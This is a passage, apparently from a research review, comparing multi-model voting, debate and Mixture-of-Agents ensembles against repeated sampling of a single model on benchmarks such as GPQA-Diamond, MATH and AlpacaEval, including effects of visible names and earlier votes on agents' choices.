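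The reply is stronger for work where the leading model varies from question to question and a user can't find out in time which one it is. The 16 lost answers on GPQA-Diamond show that the four models together had knowledge that none of them had alone, but the group has not yet been shown to make better use of it than a single good model does.

### What remains of GPQA-Diamond

Single models have since made most of the original comparison obsolete. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led OpenRouter's table with 96.5%. Epoch AI had measured 96.4% for the same model in October, according to *GPQA* on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from Artificial Analysis, which also runs its own tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%.

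All of these scores are about nine points above the 2025 group's and slightly above its oracle accuracy of 95.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026, had already reached 95.5% on the Vals AI leaderboard.

A model that scores 96.5% gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong, and some of those seven probably have no valid answer. LabIndex, another site that tracks benchmarks, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of the questions are flawed, which would put the practical ceiling at about 95%. The best models have scored higher, perhaps because a flawed question still has an official answer, which a model can guess or may have seen in training. Epoch AI calls the benchmark "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

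This leaves almost no room for a group to show an improvement. Against a model with seven errors, it would have to correct at least six and make no new ones for the McNemar test to give a p-value below 0.05. A 6–0 split gives 0.031, while 5–0 gives 0.063. If 5% of the questions are flawed, there are about ten flawed questions, more than the model's seven errors, so even a group that reasoned perfectly might not reach significance. Repeating the experiment with the models of late 2026 would require a harder and much larger set of questions.

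## What changes when voters see names and earlier votes

In the main experiment, voters saw each answer under a label such as "agent1" and could not see how the others had voted. Tian and colleagues ran GPQA-Diamond twice more, changing one of these settings each time. In one run, voters saw which model had written each answer. In the other, voters still saw anonymous labels but could also see the votes already cast, with the voters' labels and reasons.

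| Setting changed | Measure | Default | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names shown | GPT-5's votes that went to its own answer | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| Names shown | Questions on which GPT-5 won the vote | 29.8% (59) | 40.9% (81) |
| Names shown | Questions that ended in a tie | 14.1% (28) | 23.2% (46) |
| Earlier votes shown | Questions won by the answer that got the first vote | 54.1% | 67.8% |

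The changes in behavior are probably real, although the paper gives no significance tests for them. If names made no difference, two runs of 198 questions would show gaps as large as those in ties or in GPT-5's wins about one time in fifty, and a gap as large as that in the first-vote measure about one time in two hundred.

Tian and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the two extra runs, so it is less clear whether showing names and earlier votes did any harm. Names might even have helped, because Claude, by far the weakest of the four models on these questions, won less often when voters saw them. Grok 4 also won less often, while GPT-5 won more often.

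### Why self-votes settle so little

GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81% of the time even when it saw no names, compared with the 25% expected from choosing among four answers at random. Showing names added only a little to this preference. The preference is not necessarily bias, because a model will usually find its own reasoning convincing on a second reading, and it has the same gaps in its knowledge when it judges as when it answers.

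Self-votes do little to settle a disagreement. If all four agents vote for themselves, the tie-break decides. If three do, the fourth agent chooses the winner, because its vote gives one of the others two votes while the remaining two have one each. The decision then rests with the agent least attached to its own answer, even if it is the weakest model in the group.

The other three models cannot all have voted for their own answers as often as GPT-5 did. A majority needs three votes, so at least two agents must vote for another agent's answer. Under the default settings, 170 questions ended with a majority. If the published rates count only the final votes, at most 57% of all votes were self-votes, and the models other than GPT-5 voted for their own answers less than 50% of the time on average.

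Tian and colleagues count a question as a tie when no answer receives a majority, so their ties include 2–1–1 splits, which don't need the tie-break. With names shown, all 46 ties involved at least one self-vote, and 43 involved two or more. Under the default, 22 of the 28 ties involved two or more self-votes.

Even those 28 are more than nine times the group's three-question lead over Gemini, so a different rule for split votes could have put the group behind its best member or further ahead. Many of the ties probably didn't affect the score, though. Three of the four models are usually right, so the competing texts must often have given the same option. The paper does not report how often they differed.

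The tie-break, which favors the agent listed first, might also explain part of GPT-5's gain. In the published transcripts, Gemini is Agent 2, and Claude refers to Agents 1 and 2 as other agents, so if the labels follow the order in the configuration, the agent listed first was GPT-5 or Grok 4. If it was GPT-5, it won some of the extra ties without any other voter preferring its answer.

### What a name does to a judgment

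A voter that sees a name might favor its own model or defer to a model with a good reputation. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) separates the effect of the name from the effect of the writing by giving agents false labels. In one GPQA-Diamond log, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS but labeled as Google's Gemma voted for another agent labeled Gemma and gave the shared label as its reason. The other agent ran on Alibaba's Qwen, so the voter can't have recognized its own model's style.

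In another log, which appears to cover the telescope question from the previous section, a Qwen agent voted for another Qwen agent on the grounds that "Qwen models are usually reliable". The favored agent eventually won seven of nine votes. These individual cases show that a label can sway a vote, but not how often it does.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured a related effect more systematically. They gave five copies of a model the same question, showed each copy one other's answer, and let it revise its own. The prompt either identified which answer was the agent's own or listed both answers without attribution, in random order. When the two answers differed, the researchers recorded how often the agent switched to its peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). In their mathematical model, the difference between the two rates is

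$$\frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}}-\alpha_{\text{own}})+(w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{own}})}{\lVert\alpha\rVert}$$

Here α<sub>peer</sub> and α<sub>own</sub> are the strength of the agent's earlier belief in each answer, and *w*<sub>peer</sub> and *w*<sub>own</sub> are the extra weight it gives to each source. The denominator is the agent's total belief after the update. Hiding who gave each answer should make the two weights equal. If the agents are identical, the remaining difference in belief then averages to zero.

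The results were close to this prediction. On medical questions, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters switched answers 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time when it knew which was its own. Without attribution, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, attribution made agents defer more to the other answer. GPT-5's self-votes suggest the opposite, but Choi and colleagues studied smaller models that were revising answers rather than voting. They also anonymized answers more thoroughly than a label like "agent1" does, which hides a model's name from the voters but may still let an agent tell which text is its own.

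Hiding the names left accuracy largely unchanged. Choi and colleagues had expected this, because in their model a list without names adds no evidence about which answer is right, so the average belief in each answer stays the same. Their proof assumes all agents have the same probability of giving each answer, so it does not cover a group in which Claude is much weaker than the others on GPQA-Diamond. In that group, the name on an answer is evidence of its likely quality.

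### Following earlier votes

Under the default settings, which hid earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time. This is partly because the first vote counts toward the result, and partly because a good answer tends to attract both early and late votes. When voters could see earlier votes, the figure rose by 13.7 points, and only this increase can be due to herding, in which voters follow those before them. Some agents gave an answer's existing majority as a reason for choosing it.

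The largest increase, from 40.0% to 80.0%, occurred when GPT-5's answer received the first vote. Such round percentages may come from a small number of questions, but the paper does not give the counts.

Whether herding does harm depends on how soon voters give up their own judgment. Suppose four voters choose between two answers, each judges correctly 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and a coin toss settles ties. If nobody sees the other votes, the group is right 78.4% of the time. Now suppose each voter sees the earlier votes and ignores its own judgment only when one answer is two votes ahead. If the first two voters agree, the other two follow them, right or wrong. On average this corrects as many group answers as it spoils, so the group is still right 78.4% of the time, and ties fall from 26% to 18% of questions.

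But if everyone copies the first vote, the group is right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single voter. In the protocol of Tian and colleagues, the first vote comes from the agent that votes fastest, and that agent may well vote for itself. Strong herding would then let the fastest model decide.

*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025), an earlier paper by three of Tian's co-authors, studied what makes a model follow others. It showed OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini another agent's answers to questions from GPQA-Diamond. The model changed its answer 58% of the time when the other agent chose the option the model had considered second most likely, and 37% of the time when the other agent chose the option the model had considered least likely. Across six benchmarks, the model changed its answer most often when it was unsure of its own answer and thought the alternative plausible. It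 also changed its answer more often on factual questions when the other agents gave reasons. Tian and colleagues' visible votes came with reasons too, so their experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a vote from the effect of reading the argument for it.

Cho and colleagues then gave groups of five agents difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. When the agents reasoned step by step without contact, all five agreed on 28% of questions, correctly on 23% and wrongly on 5%. When each agent instead saw the others' answers in the most persuasive form, with reasons, a mention of the author's graduate degree, and disagreeing answers first, all five agreed on 54% of questions, correctly on 29% and wrongly on 25%. Most of the added agreement was on wrong answers, so a user who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled much more often.

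In *POIROT* (2026), agents in a failed multi-agent system voted on which of them had caused the failure, either independently or after reading each other's self-assessments. Reading the self-assessments raised the share of unanimous votes from 0–39% to 30–79%, depending on the model and benchmark.

On a benchmark of trading agents, a harmless oddity made accuracy collapse for most kinds of fault. A data feed contained financial results from the future, and most agents mentioned this in their reports. Agents that voted alone usually named the real fault. But after reading that most of the others had flagged a particular analyst, they added that analyst to their votes, and the group blamed it instead of the real source of the fault. The agents had read reports rather than votes, but reading the reasons for earlier votes carries the same risk.

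### Two votes without names

The quotations in both published transcripts use labels like "Agent 2", so model names probably played no part in either result.

In the quasar question, the light drops sharply at wavelengths below 790 nanometers. Without the expansion of the universe, hydrogen between the quasar and Earth would cause this drop at 121.6 nanometers, so the expansion has stretched the light by a factor of 6.5. That gives a distance of about 8.0 gigaparsecs in the universe the question describes.

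As described in the previous section, Claude corrected its first answer of 6 because it had seen two contradictory answers, 6 and 9. If it had seen only the 6, it might have had no reason to check.

The answer to the telescope question depended on whether to count Canopus, one of its six stars. Four of the others are identical except for their distances of 5, 10, 50 and 200 parsecs. Their apparent magnitudes are about 13.5, 15.0, 18.5 and 21.5, where higher numbers mean fainter stars, and only the first two are bright enough. The fifth, Polaris, never rises above the horizon at the observatory. Counting Canopus gives three instead of the correct answer, two.

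The voter's stated reasons supported the answer "two", but it voted for a text whose answer was "three". Hiding names and votes does not prevent this kind of mistake, because the voter judged the explanation and apparently did not check it against the chosen option.

### Seven decision rules

Kaesberg and colleagues also found that answers that look right but contain errors can easily mislead voters. They compared four kinds of voting with three kinds of consensus. In simple voting, each agent votes for one answer. In ranked voting, agents put the answers in order. In approval voting, they can support as many answers as they like. In cumulative voting, they divide up to 25 points among the answers. The consensus rules require agreement from more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents.

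The results below are for groups of three agents running on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents often approved every answer.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SQuAD 2.0 | StrategyQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, reasoning step by step | 53.1 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 29.5 |
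| Voting, average | 51.7 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 54.8 |
| Consensus, average | 54.0 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 43.6 | 58.4 | 28.4 |

The first three benchmarks mainly test knowledge, and the other three mainly test reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge and voting for reasoning. Their recommendation of voting is based on MuSR and the reading test SQuAD, since the two methods were almost equal on StrategyQA.

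The MuSR result is hard to interpret because the single model and the consensus groups scored below 30%, which is worse than random guessing. This suggests that something other than poor reasoning lowered their scores. They may have failed to give answers in the required form. On GPQA, all three scores are only slightly above chance, and the gap between voting and consensus is smaller than the variation between runs.

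Kaesberg and colleagues also varied what agents could see when they judged a final answer. Agents that saw the discussion history challenged the answer less often, but answer quality stayed about the same. Tian and colleagues found large effects, but the two experiments measured different things. A voter can choose a different text without changing which option wins, so votes can change a great deal while accuracy barely changes. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern when they hid attribution.

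The groups also differed in ways that affect ties. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, simple voting almost never tied. Each group had three agents, so a 2–2 split was impossible. The agents had already talked for three rounds before voting, and a tie led to more discussion and another vote. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so none could favor an answer because of the model that gave it.

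### When the majority is wrong

Neither experiment controlled whether the majority was right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) controlled this in panels of AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about science and technology, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever had a market. Before the debate, the researchers gave each judge either a true or a false belief about the general topic. They set up panels of three or seven judges so that one side had a majority of one. After the debate, the judges discussed the question among themselves or voted.

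In three-judge panels of only Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Forced consensus also lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Much of the drop came from panels where most judges had started with the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

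Minority judges were no more likely to keep their answer when it was correct. Without forced consensus, those who had been given the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those given the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. The first group had reported slightly more confidence beforehand. After the researchers adjusted for confidence, the difference was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones.

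Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven identical models. In the mixed panels, minority judges gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time. These results are encouraging for groups like Tian and colleagues', which has four models from different developers. But the mixed panels' prompts also included different personas, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

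Carro and colleagues had human judges talk in groups of two to four, without setting up right or wrong majorities. Individual accuracy in these groups was 52.0% before the judges read the debate, 63.0% after they read it, and 62.2% after they talked. The gain from reading was not statistically significant. When the researchers instead combined human judges' separate answers by vote, the group decision was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with people.

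## Several samples of the best model against a mixture of models

Tian and colleagues did not compare their group of models with repeated samples from the best model in it, which would be a stronger baseline than a single answer. Other researchers have made this comparison with other groups, often synthesizing answers instead of voting, and their work goes back to a method from 2024.

### Mixture-of-Agents

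*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges models in layers. Each model in the first layer answers alone. Each model in the next layer reads all those answers and writes its own, and a single model, the aggregator, writes the final answer. The prompt includes a warning that some of the earlier answers may be biased or wrong, and an instruction to write a better answer instead of copying one.

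The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended instructions typical of real use. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one GPT-4 wrote and estimates how likely the tested response is to be preferred. The average of these estimates is the win rate, which the benchmark adjusts so that longer responses gain no advantage. Six open-weight models arranged in three layers reached 65.1%. The best of the six, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 51.3% alone, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, the previous leader, scored 57.5%.

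To test whether using different models mattered, Wang, Wang and colleagues took a two-layer version and drew all six first-layer answers (the proposals) from one model. The score fell from 61.3% to 56.7%, and they concluded that different models contribute more than repeated samples do. But the paper also lists the score with each of the six models as the only source of proposals. The score with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat was 56.7%, so Qwen was evidently the single model in the comparison, and it was only the second best of the six. With WizardLM as the source, the score was 63.8%, 2.5 points above the mixture.

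### Drawing every proposal from the best model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* and named it Self-MoA. They kept the prompt and the aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, and drew six samples from WizardLM. Self-MoA scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 6.6 points above the two-layer mixture of six models, which scored 59.1%. WizardLM, the best model in the mixture, scored 53.1% when it answered once.

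The gap may be somewhat smaller, since Wang, Wang and colleagues had measured 61.3% for what appears to be the same mixture. Their three-layer version almost matched Self-MoA, but it needs 13 calls per instruction, compared with seven for Self-MoA.

A second model wrote the final text in the WizardLM test, so the result is not purely a single-model result. Li and colleagues also tried two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2, each of which wrote four proposals and then combined them itself. Their scores rose much less, from 76.7% to 78.5% and from 72.4% to 75.0%.

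They then used three benchmarks with definite answers: a corrected version of the multi-subject exam MMLU, CRUX (predicting the inputs or outputs of short Python functions) and MATH (competition problems). They took three small models, each the best at one benchmark, and tested 13 ways of dividing six proposals among them.

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the benchmark, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
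| Highest score among the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six samples of the best model, same aggregator as the mixtures | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Samples of the best model, which also aggregates | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture did worse than one answer from the best model. This was partly because of the aggregator, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scores only 36% on CRUX and 54% on MATH by itself. With the same aggregator, several samples of the best model beat the best mixture by 3.8 points on CRUX and 0.8 on MATH. On MMLU, the lead was 0.1 points, or about three questions out of 3,000.

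Repeated sampling also sometimes gave little improvement. On MATH, it beat a single answer by only 0.2 points, and only when the specialized math model aggregated the samples. That model has a short context window, so it combined three samples instead of six.

These comparisons also assume that the user knows which model is best for each benchmark. Li and colleagues therefore built a task that should favor mixtures, by drawing questions equally from all three benchmarks without revealing which benchmark each question came from. Six samples of the model with the best average scored 59.69%. Two of the 13 mixtures beat this, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and the other 11 did worse. With 13 mixtures tried, two leads this small could easily be luck.

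A simpler method would have beaten all of them by identifying each question's type and sending it once to the right specialist. It would have averaged 61.7%, compared with 60.04% for the best mixture, which makes seven calls. This would be realistic here because questions about code and competition problems are easy to tell apart, but it would not help where nobody can tell from the question which model will do better.

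### Quality and diversity

Li and colleagues attribute their results to a trade-off between variety and quality. Adding a different model makes the proposals more varied, but a weaker one lowers their average quality. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the six models averaged 37.3% when used alone, almost 16 points below WizardLM. The benefit of the mixture's variety had to outweigh this loss in quality for the mixture to come out ahead.

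To measure the two effects, they took about 70 sets of proposals for each benchmark, with different models and sampling temperatures, and fitted the equation

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

Here *t* is the accuracy of the final answers, *q* is the average accuracy of the six proposers, and *d* is the diversity of their responses, measured by the Vendi score. This score is the effective number of different responses in a set, so six nearly identical responses score close to 1 and six unrelated ones score close to 6.

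Li and colleagues expressed *q* and *d* in standard deviations so that their coefficients could be compared. An increase of one standard deviation in quality was associated with a gain of 2.6 points on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH. The same increase in diversity was associated with gains of 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 points. Diversity therefore helped on all three benchmarks when quality stayed the same, but quality mattered more.

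How much more quality matters than diversity depends on the models. The three specialists' accuracy on CRUX ranged from 28% to 50%, so one standard deviation of quality was a large difference. In a group of equally good models, quality would hardly vary and diversity could decide the result. Li and colleagues tested two models with nearly the same accuracy on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B (66.4%) and Qwen2-7B (66.2%). Aggregating six Llama samples led to 71.3%, six Qwen samples to 69.0%, and three of each to 70.7%. Models with similar accuracy can thus differ in how useful their proposals are to an aggregator, and mixing these two gave a result between those of the single models.

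Mixing lowers quality much less in the group that Tian and colleagues built, because three of its four models were almost equally accurate on GPQA-Diamond. The results for small models from 2024 therefore don't show that repeated samples from Gemini would have beaten that group. A later section covers a test of 2026 models matched for quality.

A weak model may also do more damage under synthesis than under voting, because one well-written wrong proposal may mislead an aggregator but counts as only one vote. A mixture that fails under synthesis might therefore succeed under voting. Two methods that combine answers by vote or by consistency did better than the mixtures above.

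### Asking a second model when the first is unsure

*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced ModelSwitch, which divides a fixed number of samples equally among several models. It samples the strongest model first and stops if all of that model's samples give the same answer, which it returns. Otherwise it samples the next model. If no model is fully consistent, it takes a vote over all the samples, with more weight for models that have more consistent answers and a better record.

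Adding a second model can correct mistakes that more samples from the first would reinforce. Suppose the right answer is A. One model answers A 40% of the time, B 50% and C 10%. Another answers A 45% of the time, B 5% and C 50%. With enough samples, voting within the first model will return B, and voting within the second will return C. If their samples are pooled and count equally, A wins with 42.5% of the votes, against 30% for C and 27.5% for B, but only because the two models' most common wrong answers are different.

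Chen, Xun and colleagues gave ModelSwitch and repeated sampling the same maximum of 16 samples per question. On MathBench, a mathematics benchmark, a single answer from the better model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was right 72.7% of the time. Sixteen samples from it raised this to 75.3%, and ModelSwitch with Gemini and GPT-4o mini reached 79.7% with an average of 10.5 samples. Repetition therefore accounts for 2.6 points of the seven-point gain, and the second model for the other 4.4. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 300 questions, which would make ModelSwitch's lead over repeated sampling 13 questions. Some of that lead could be luck, but ModelSwitch also beat repeated sampling of the better model on the other five benchmarks.

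In a test with smaller models, drawing more samples from one model did not raise its accuracy to that of a mixture. Gemma-2-9B scored 73.7% on MathBench with 512 samples per question, while ModelSwitch with Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B scored 75% with at most 48 samples.

The paper's largest gain comes from a weaker comparison, because the best single model answered only once. On MMLU-Pro, ModelSwitch scored 63.2% with three models and up to 15 samples, 10.2 points more than the single model's 53%. The same experiment is more useful for comparing ways to combine answers, since Mixture-of-Agents used the same three models and the same budget. It scored 52.6%, slightly below the single answer.

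*SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines small models using another rule based on consistency. Each model answers three times, and the program returns the most frequent answer from the model that gave the same answer most often. If two models are equally consistent, the program uses the one that did better on earlier questions. In the table, "best model, repeated" means the most common answer among several samples from the best model.

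| | MATH | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, one answer | 56.8 | 38.9 | 84.2 |
| Best model, repeated | 58.0 | 42.4 | 86.8 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 51.4 | 33.3 | 81.6 |
| SLM-MUX, three models | 61.8 | 42.1 | 87.8 |

SLM-MUX scored 3.2 to 5.0 points higher than a single answer. Compared with repeated sampling, it scored 3.8 points higher on MATH, 1.0 higher on GSM8K, and 0.3 lower on GPQA. All three of these differences are smaller than two standard errors.

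Wang, Wan and colleagues then searched for pairs of models with complementary strengths. On new questions, the best pairs scored 4.3 to 4.5 points higher than the better model alone, which again gave only one answer per question. If repeated sampling helped that model as much as it did in the first experiment, the gains would shrink to roughly 3.3 points on MATH, 0.9 on GPQA and 1.7 on GSM8K.

Larger groups did not always help. On GPQA, accuracy peaked at two models, although oracle accuracy kept rising up to five. Each new model answered some questions that the others could not, but it also consistently repeated some wrong answers, which the rule cannot distinguish from right ones.

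### Choosing members that work well together

In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing the most accurate or the most diverse proposers. They combined eight models with five prompts to get 40 possible proposers, then looked for the five that most helped a given aggregator. Their most successful method adds proposers one at a time. At each step, it tries each candidate alongside those already chosen, measures the aggregator's accuracy on 400 questions with known answers, and keeps the candidate that gives the highest accuracy.

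On competition problems labeled AIME, this team scored 65.4%, while five proposals from the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 34.9%. The 30-point gap is misleading because the aggregator, Aya Expanse, evidently turned many of Gemini's right answers into wrong ones. Gemini alone scored between 45.9% and 50.4%, depending on the prompt, and Aya Expanse alone scored about 25%.

Zhang and colleagues also report results from having a program count the answers, which allow a fairer comparison. On each benchmark, one model was the most accurate under all five prompts, so counting the best model's answer for each prompt amounts to asking that model five times. CLadder, in the table, consists of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect.

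| | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, one answer | 45.9–50.4 | 77.5–80.3 | 64.2–65.7 |
| Best model, five answers counted | 58.0 | 79.3 | 73.6 |
| Eight models, one answer each, counted | 58.3 | 81.6 | 71.9 |
| All 40 answers counted | 62.7 | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| Five proposers chosen as a team, with an aggregator | 65.4 | 81.2 | 73.8 |

The eight models did about as well as the best model asked five times, even though they had three more votes. They scored 0.3 points higher on AIME and 2.3 higher on CLadder, but 1.7 lower on MMLU-Pro. The chosen team beat the repeated best model by 7.4 points on AIME, 1.9 on CLadder and 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that a carefully chosen mixture can beat repeated sampling, but the gain is clear on only one of the three benchmarks.

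The result also depended on the aggregator. The table shows the better of the two tried on each benchmark. With the other, the same selection method produced teams that scored 50.1% on AIME, no better than Gemini alone, and 50.2% on MMLU-Pro, about 15 points below the best single model.

Zhang and colleagues' data also help explain why neither accuracy nor diversity alone is enough. On AIME, five proposals from one model were usually nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A team chosen for diversity most often had two or three right out of five. An aggregator that needs a clear majority will miss the right answer in many of those cases, while one that can recognize a single right answer gains little from having five of them.

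### Baselines that create or hide a gain

*ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) reports a far larger gain than any of these. In the system, one model divides a question into three sub-questions, three models each analyze one, and another model call merges the analyses into an answer. The system scored 94.0% on 300 questions from GSM8K. Alone, its members scored 44.0% (DeepSeek-chat), 41.3% (Grok-2) and 27.7% (GPT-4o mini), and a majority vote among them scored 39.7%.

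The single-model scores are too low to be believable measures of what these models can do. Even PaLM did better on these grade-school problems in 2022. Chen, Xun and colleagues plotted GPT-4o mini's accuracy on GSM8K on a scale from 92% to 96%. Judged against that range, ORCH did about as well as GPT-4o mini, one of its members, can do alone.

The likely explanation is that the members had no chance to write out their reasoning. In the vote, each model returns only its final choice, while ORCH asks each model for an analysis of about 500 words. The single models responded in 0.6 to 1.4 seconds and ORCH in 11.5 seconds, which fits this account. The gains were also larger on benchmarks that require more reasoning, as one would expect if written reasoning caused them. ORCH led its best member by 4.6 points on MMLU, where many questions test recall, by 17.6 on the harder MMLU-Pro, and by 50 on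 GSM8K, where almost every problem takes several steps.

Removing one of the three models lowered the MMLU-Pro score by only 3.3 points. Zhou and Chan did not test GPT-4o mini writing all three analyses and merging them itself, which would have been a useful control.

*DeliberationBench*, by Kaushal and Singh (2026), has the opposite problem, because its "best-single" baseline is stronger than the name suggests. Five small models each answered 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o reads all five models' answers and picks one, so the baseline is itself a mixed group with a judge. The paper compares it with three other ways of choosing among the answers: a ranking, a scoring scheme and a debate. The baseline won 82.5% of the time, and the debate, the best of the other three, won 13.8%. This result doesn't show that one good model beats a group.

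GPT-4o judged which method had won, and it had also made the final choice in the baseline and the debate. Together, those two methods won 96% of the time. The weaker GPT-4o mini made the final choice in the ranking and the scoring scheme, which won 3.2% and 0.6% of the time. GPT-4o may have favored answers because it had picked them. But a second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 78.1% of the baseline's wins, so this bias is less likely to be the whole explanation.

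The four win rates add up to 100%, so each question apparently had one winner, and equally good methods would each win 25% of the time. Kaushal and Singh don't report a score for any of the five models working alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the debate, or even the winning baseline, beat the strongest of them.

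## One vote compared with several rounds of discussion

Tian and colleagues did not compare their protocol with a plain count of the four first answers, so their results can't show whether the extra turns of reading and revising helped. Other researchers have made that comparison by asking several agents a question, counting their first answers, letting them read one another's answers and revise for a few rounds, and then counting again. Papers usually call this multi-agent debate, although the agents rarely have to defend an assigned side.

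### Five copies of one model

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five agents, all copies of one small model, on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover arithmetic, grade-school word problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. In one arrangement, every agent read all the others' answers. In a sparse arrangement, each agent read only some of them, and in a centralized one, a single agent merged the answers after each round. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

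| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Count of five first answers | 76.91 | 72.42 |
| All read all, two rounds | 73.77 | 69.29 |
| All read all, five rounds | 70.50 | 67.61 |
| Sparse, two rounds | 73.30 | 69.90 |
| Centralized, two rounds | 65.51 | 60.94 |

With both models, the vote count beat all nine combinations of arrangement and discussion length, leading the best of them by 3.1 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. It also needed far fewer answers. The vote count takes five, while five agents that all revise in every round write 15 in a two-round discussion and 30 in a five-round one. In the first two arrangements, going from two rounds to five lowered the average, as Kaesberg and colleagues also found with their groups.

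Qwen's result depends heavily on one benchmark, a set of 100 arithmetic problems of the form *a* + *b* × *c* + *d* − *e* ÷ *f*. The single vote got 99% of these right, and the best discussion got 76%. Without this benchmark, the best discussion averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points without it. A single vote therefore seems to capture nearly all of the benefit with a third of the calls, and sometimes does better than discussion.

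With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the count and the discussions never differed by more than about 1.5 points.

Earlier papers had reported that discussion beats voting, and Choi and colleagues found that one possible reason was how programs extracted the final answers. When they scored Qwen on the word problems with the method from an earlier debate paper, voting got 67.0% and two rounds of discussion got 75.3%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting got 94.0% and discussion got 88.7%. The older method had marked many correct answers wrong because it couldn't find them in the text. Some of the published gains may therefore have come from answers that were easier to extract rather than from better reasoning.

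### Why the average belief stays the same

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues use a model in which agents simply count. Each agent holds a positive number for every possible answer, and a larger number means more belief. Formally, these numbers (α) are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. To answer, an agent draws one set of probabilities from it and then draws an answer from that set. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of answer *k* is its share of the total:

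$$P(k) = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

After reading a round of answers, the agent adds 1 to an answer's number for each agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose there are two possible answers and five agents, and each agent starts with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each is then right with probability 3/5, or 60%. On average, three of the five answers an agent reads will be right and two wrong, so its expected belief in the right answer after one round is

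$$\frac{3 + 5 \times 0.6}{5 + 5} = 0.6$$

The belief does change in individual runs. If four of the five agents answer correctly, the numbers become 7 and 3, and the belief rises to 70%. If only two do, the numbers become 5 and 5, and the belief falls to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible results average exactly 60%, and the same holds for every later round. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value.

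In the same example, a majority vote on the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time, 8.3 points above the average agent's 60%. If the agents discuss for one round before voting, the vote is right 66.7% of the time. The average agent is no less accurate after the discussion, but all five have now read the same five answers, so an unlucky first round misleads them together, and a vote is less able to correct shared errors.

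Choi and colleagues also prove two lower limits on the accuracy of a vote. The first applies only when the number of agents exceeds *K*/Δ², where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the next most likely one. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that means more than 100 agents. The second holds for a group of any size if each agent is right more than half the time, but it is very loose for small groups. For the five agents above, it guarantees only that the vote is right at least 9.5% of the time, while the exact figure is 68.3%.

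### Where real agents depart from the model

The model adds 1 to an answer's count whether an agent gives a careful derivation or a bare guess. Real agents also read each other's reasons, so their belief in the right answer should rise if the arguments for it are more convincing on average, and fall if fluent wrong arguments persuade them more often.

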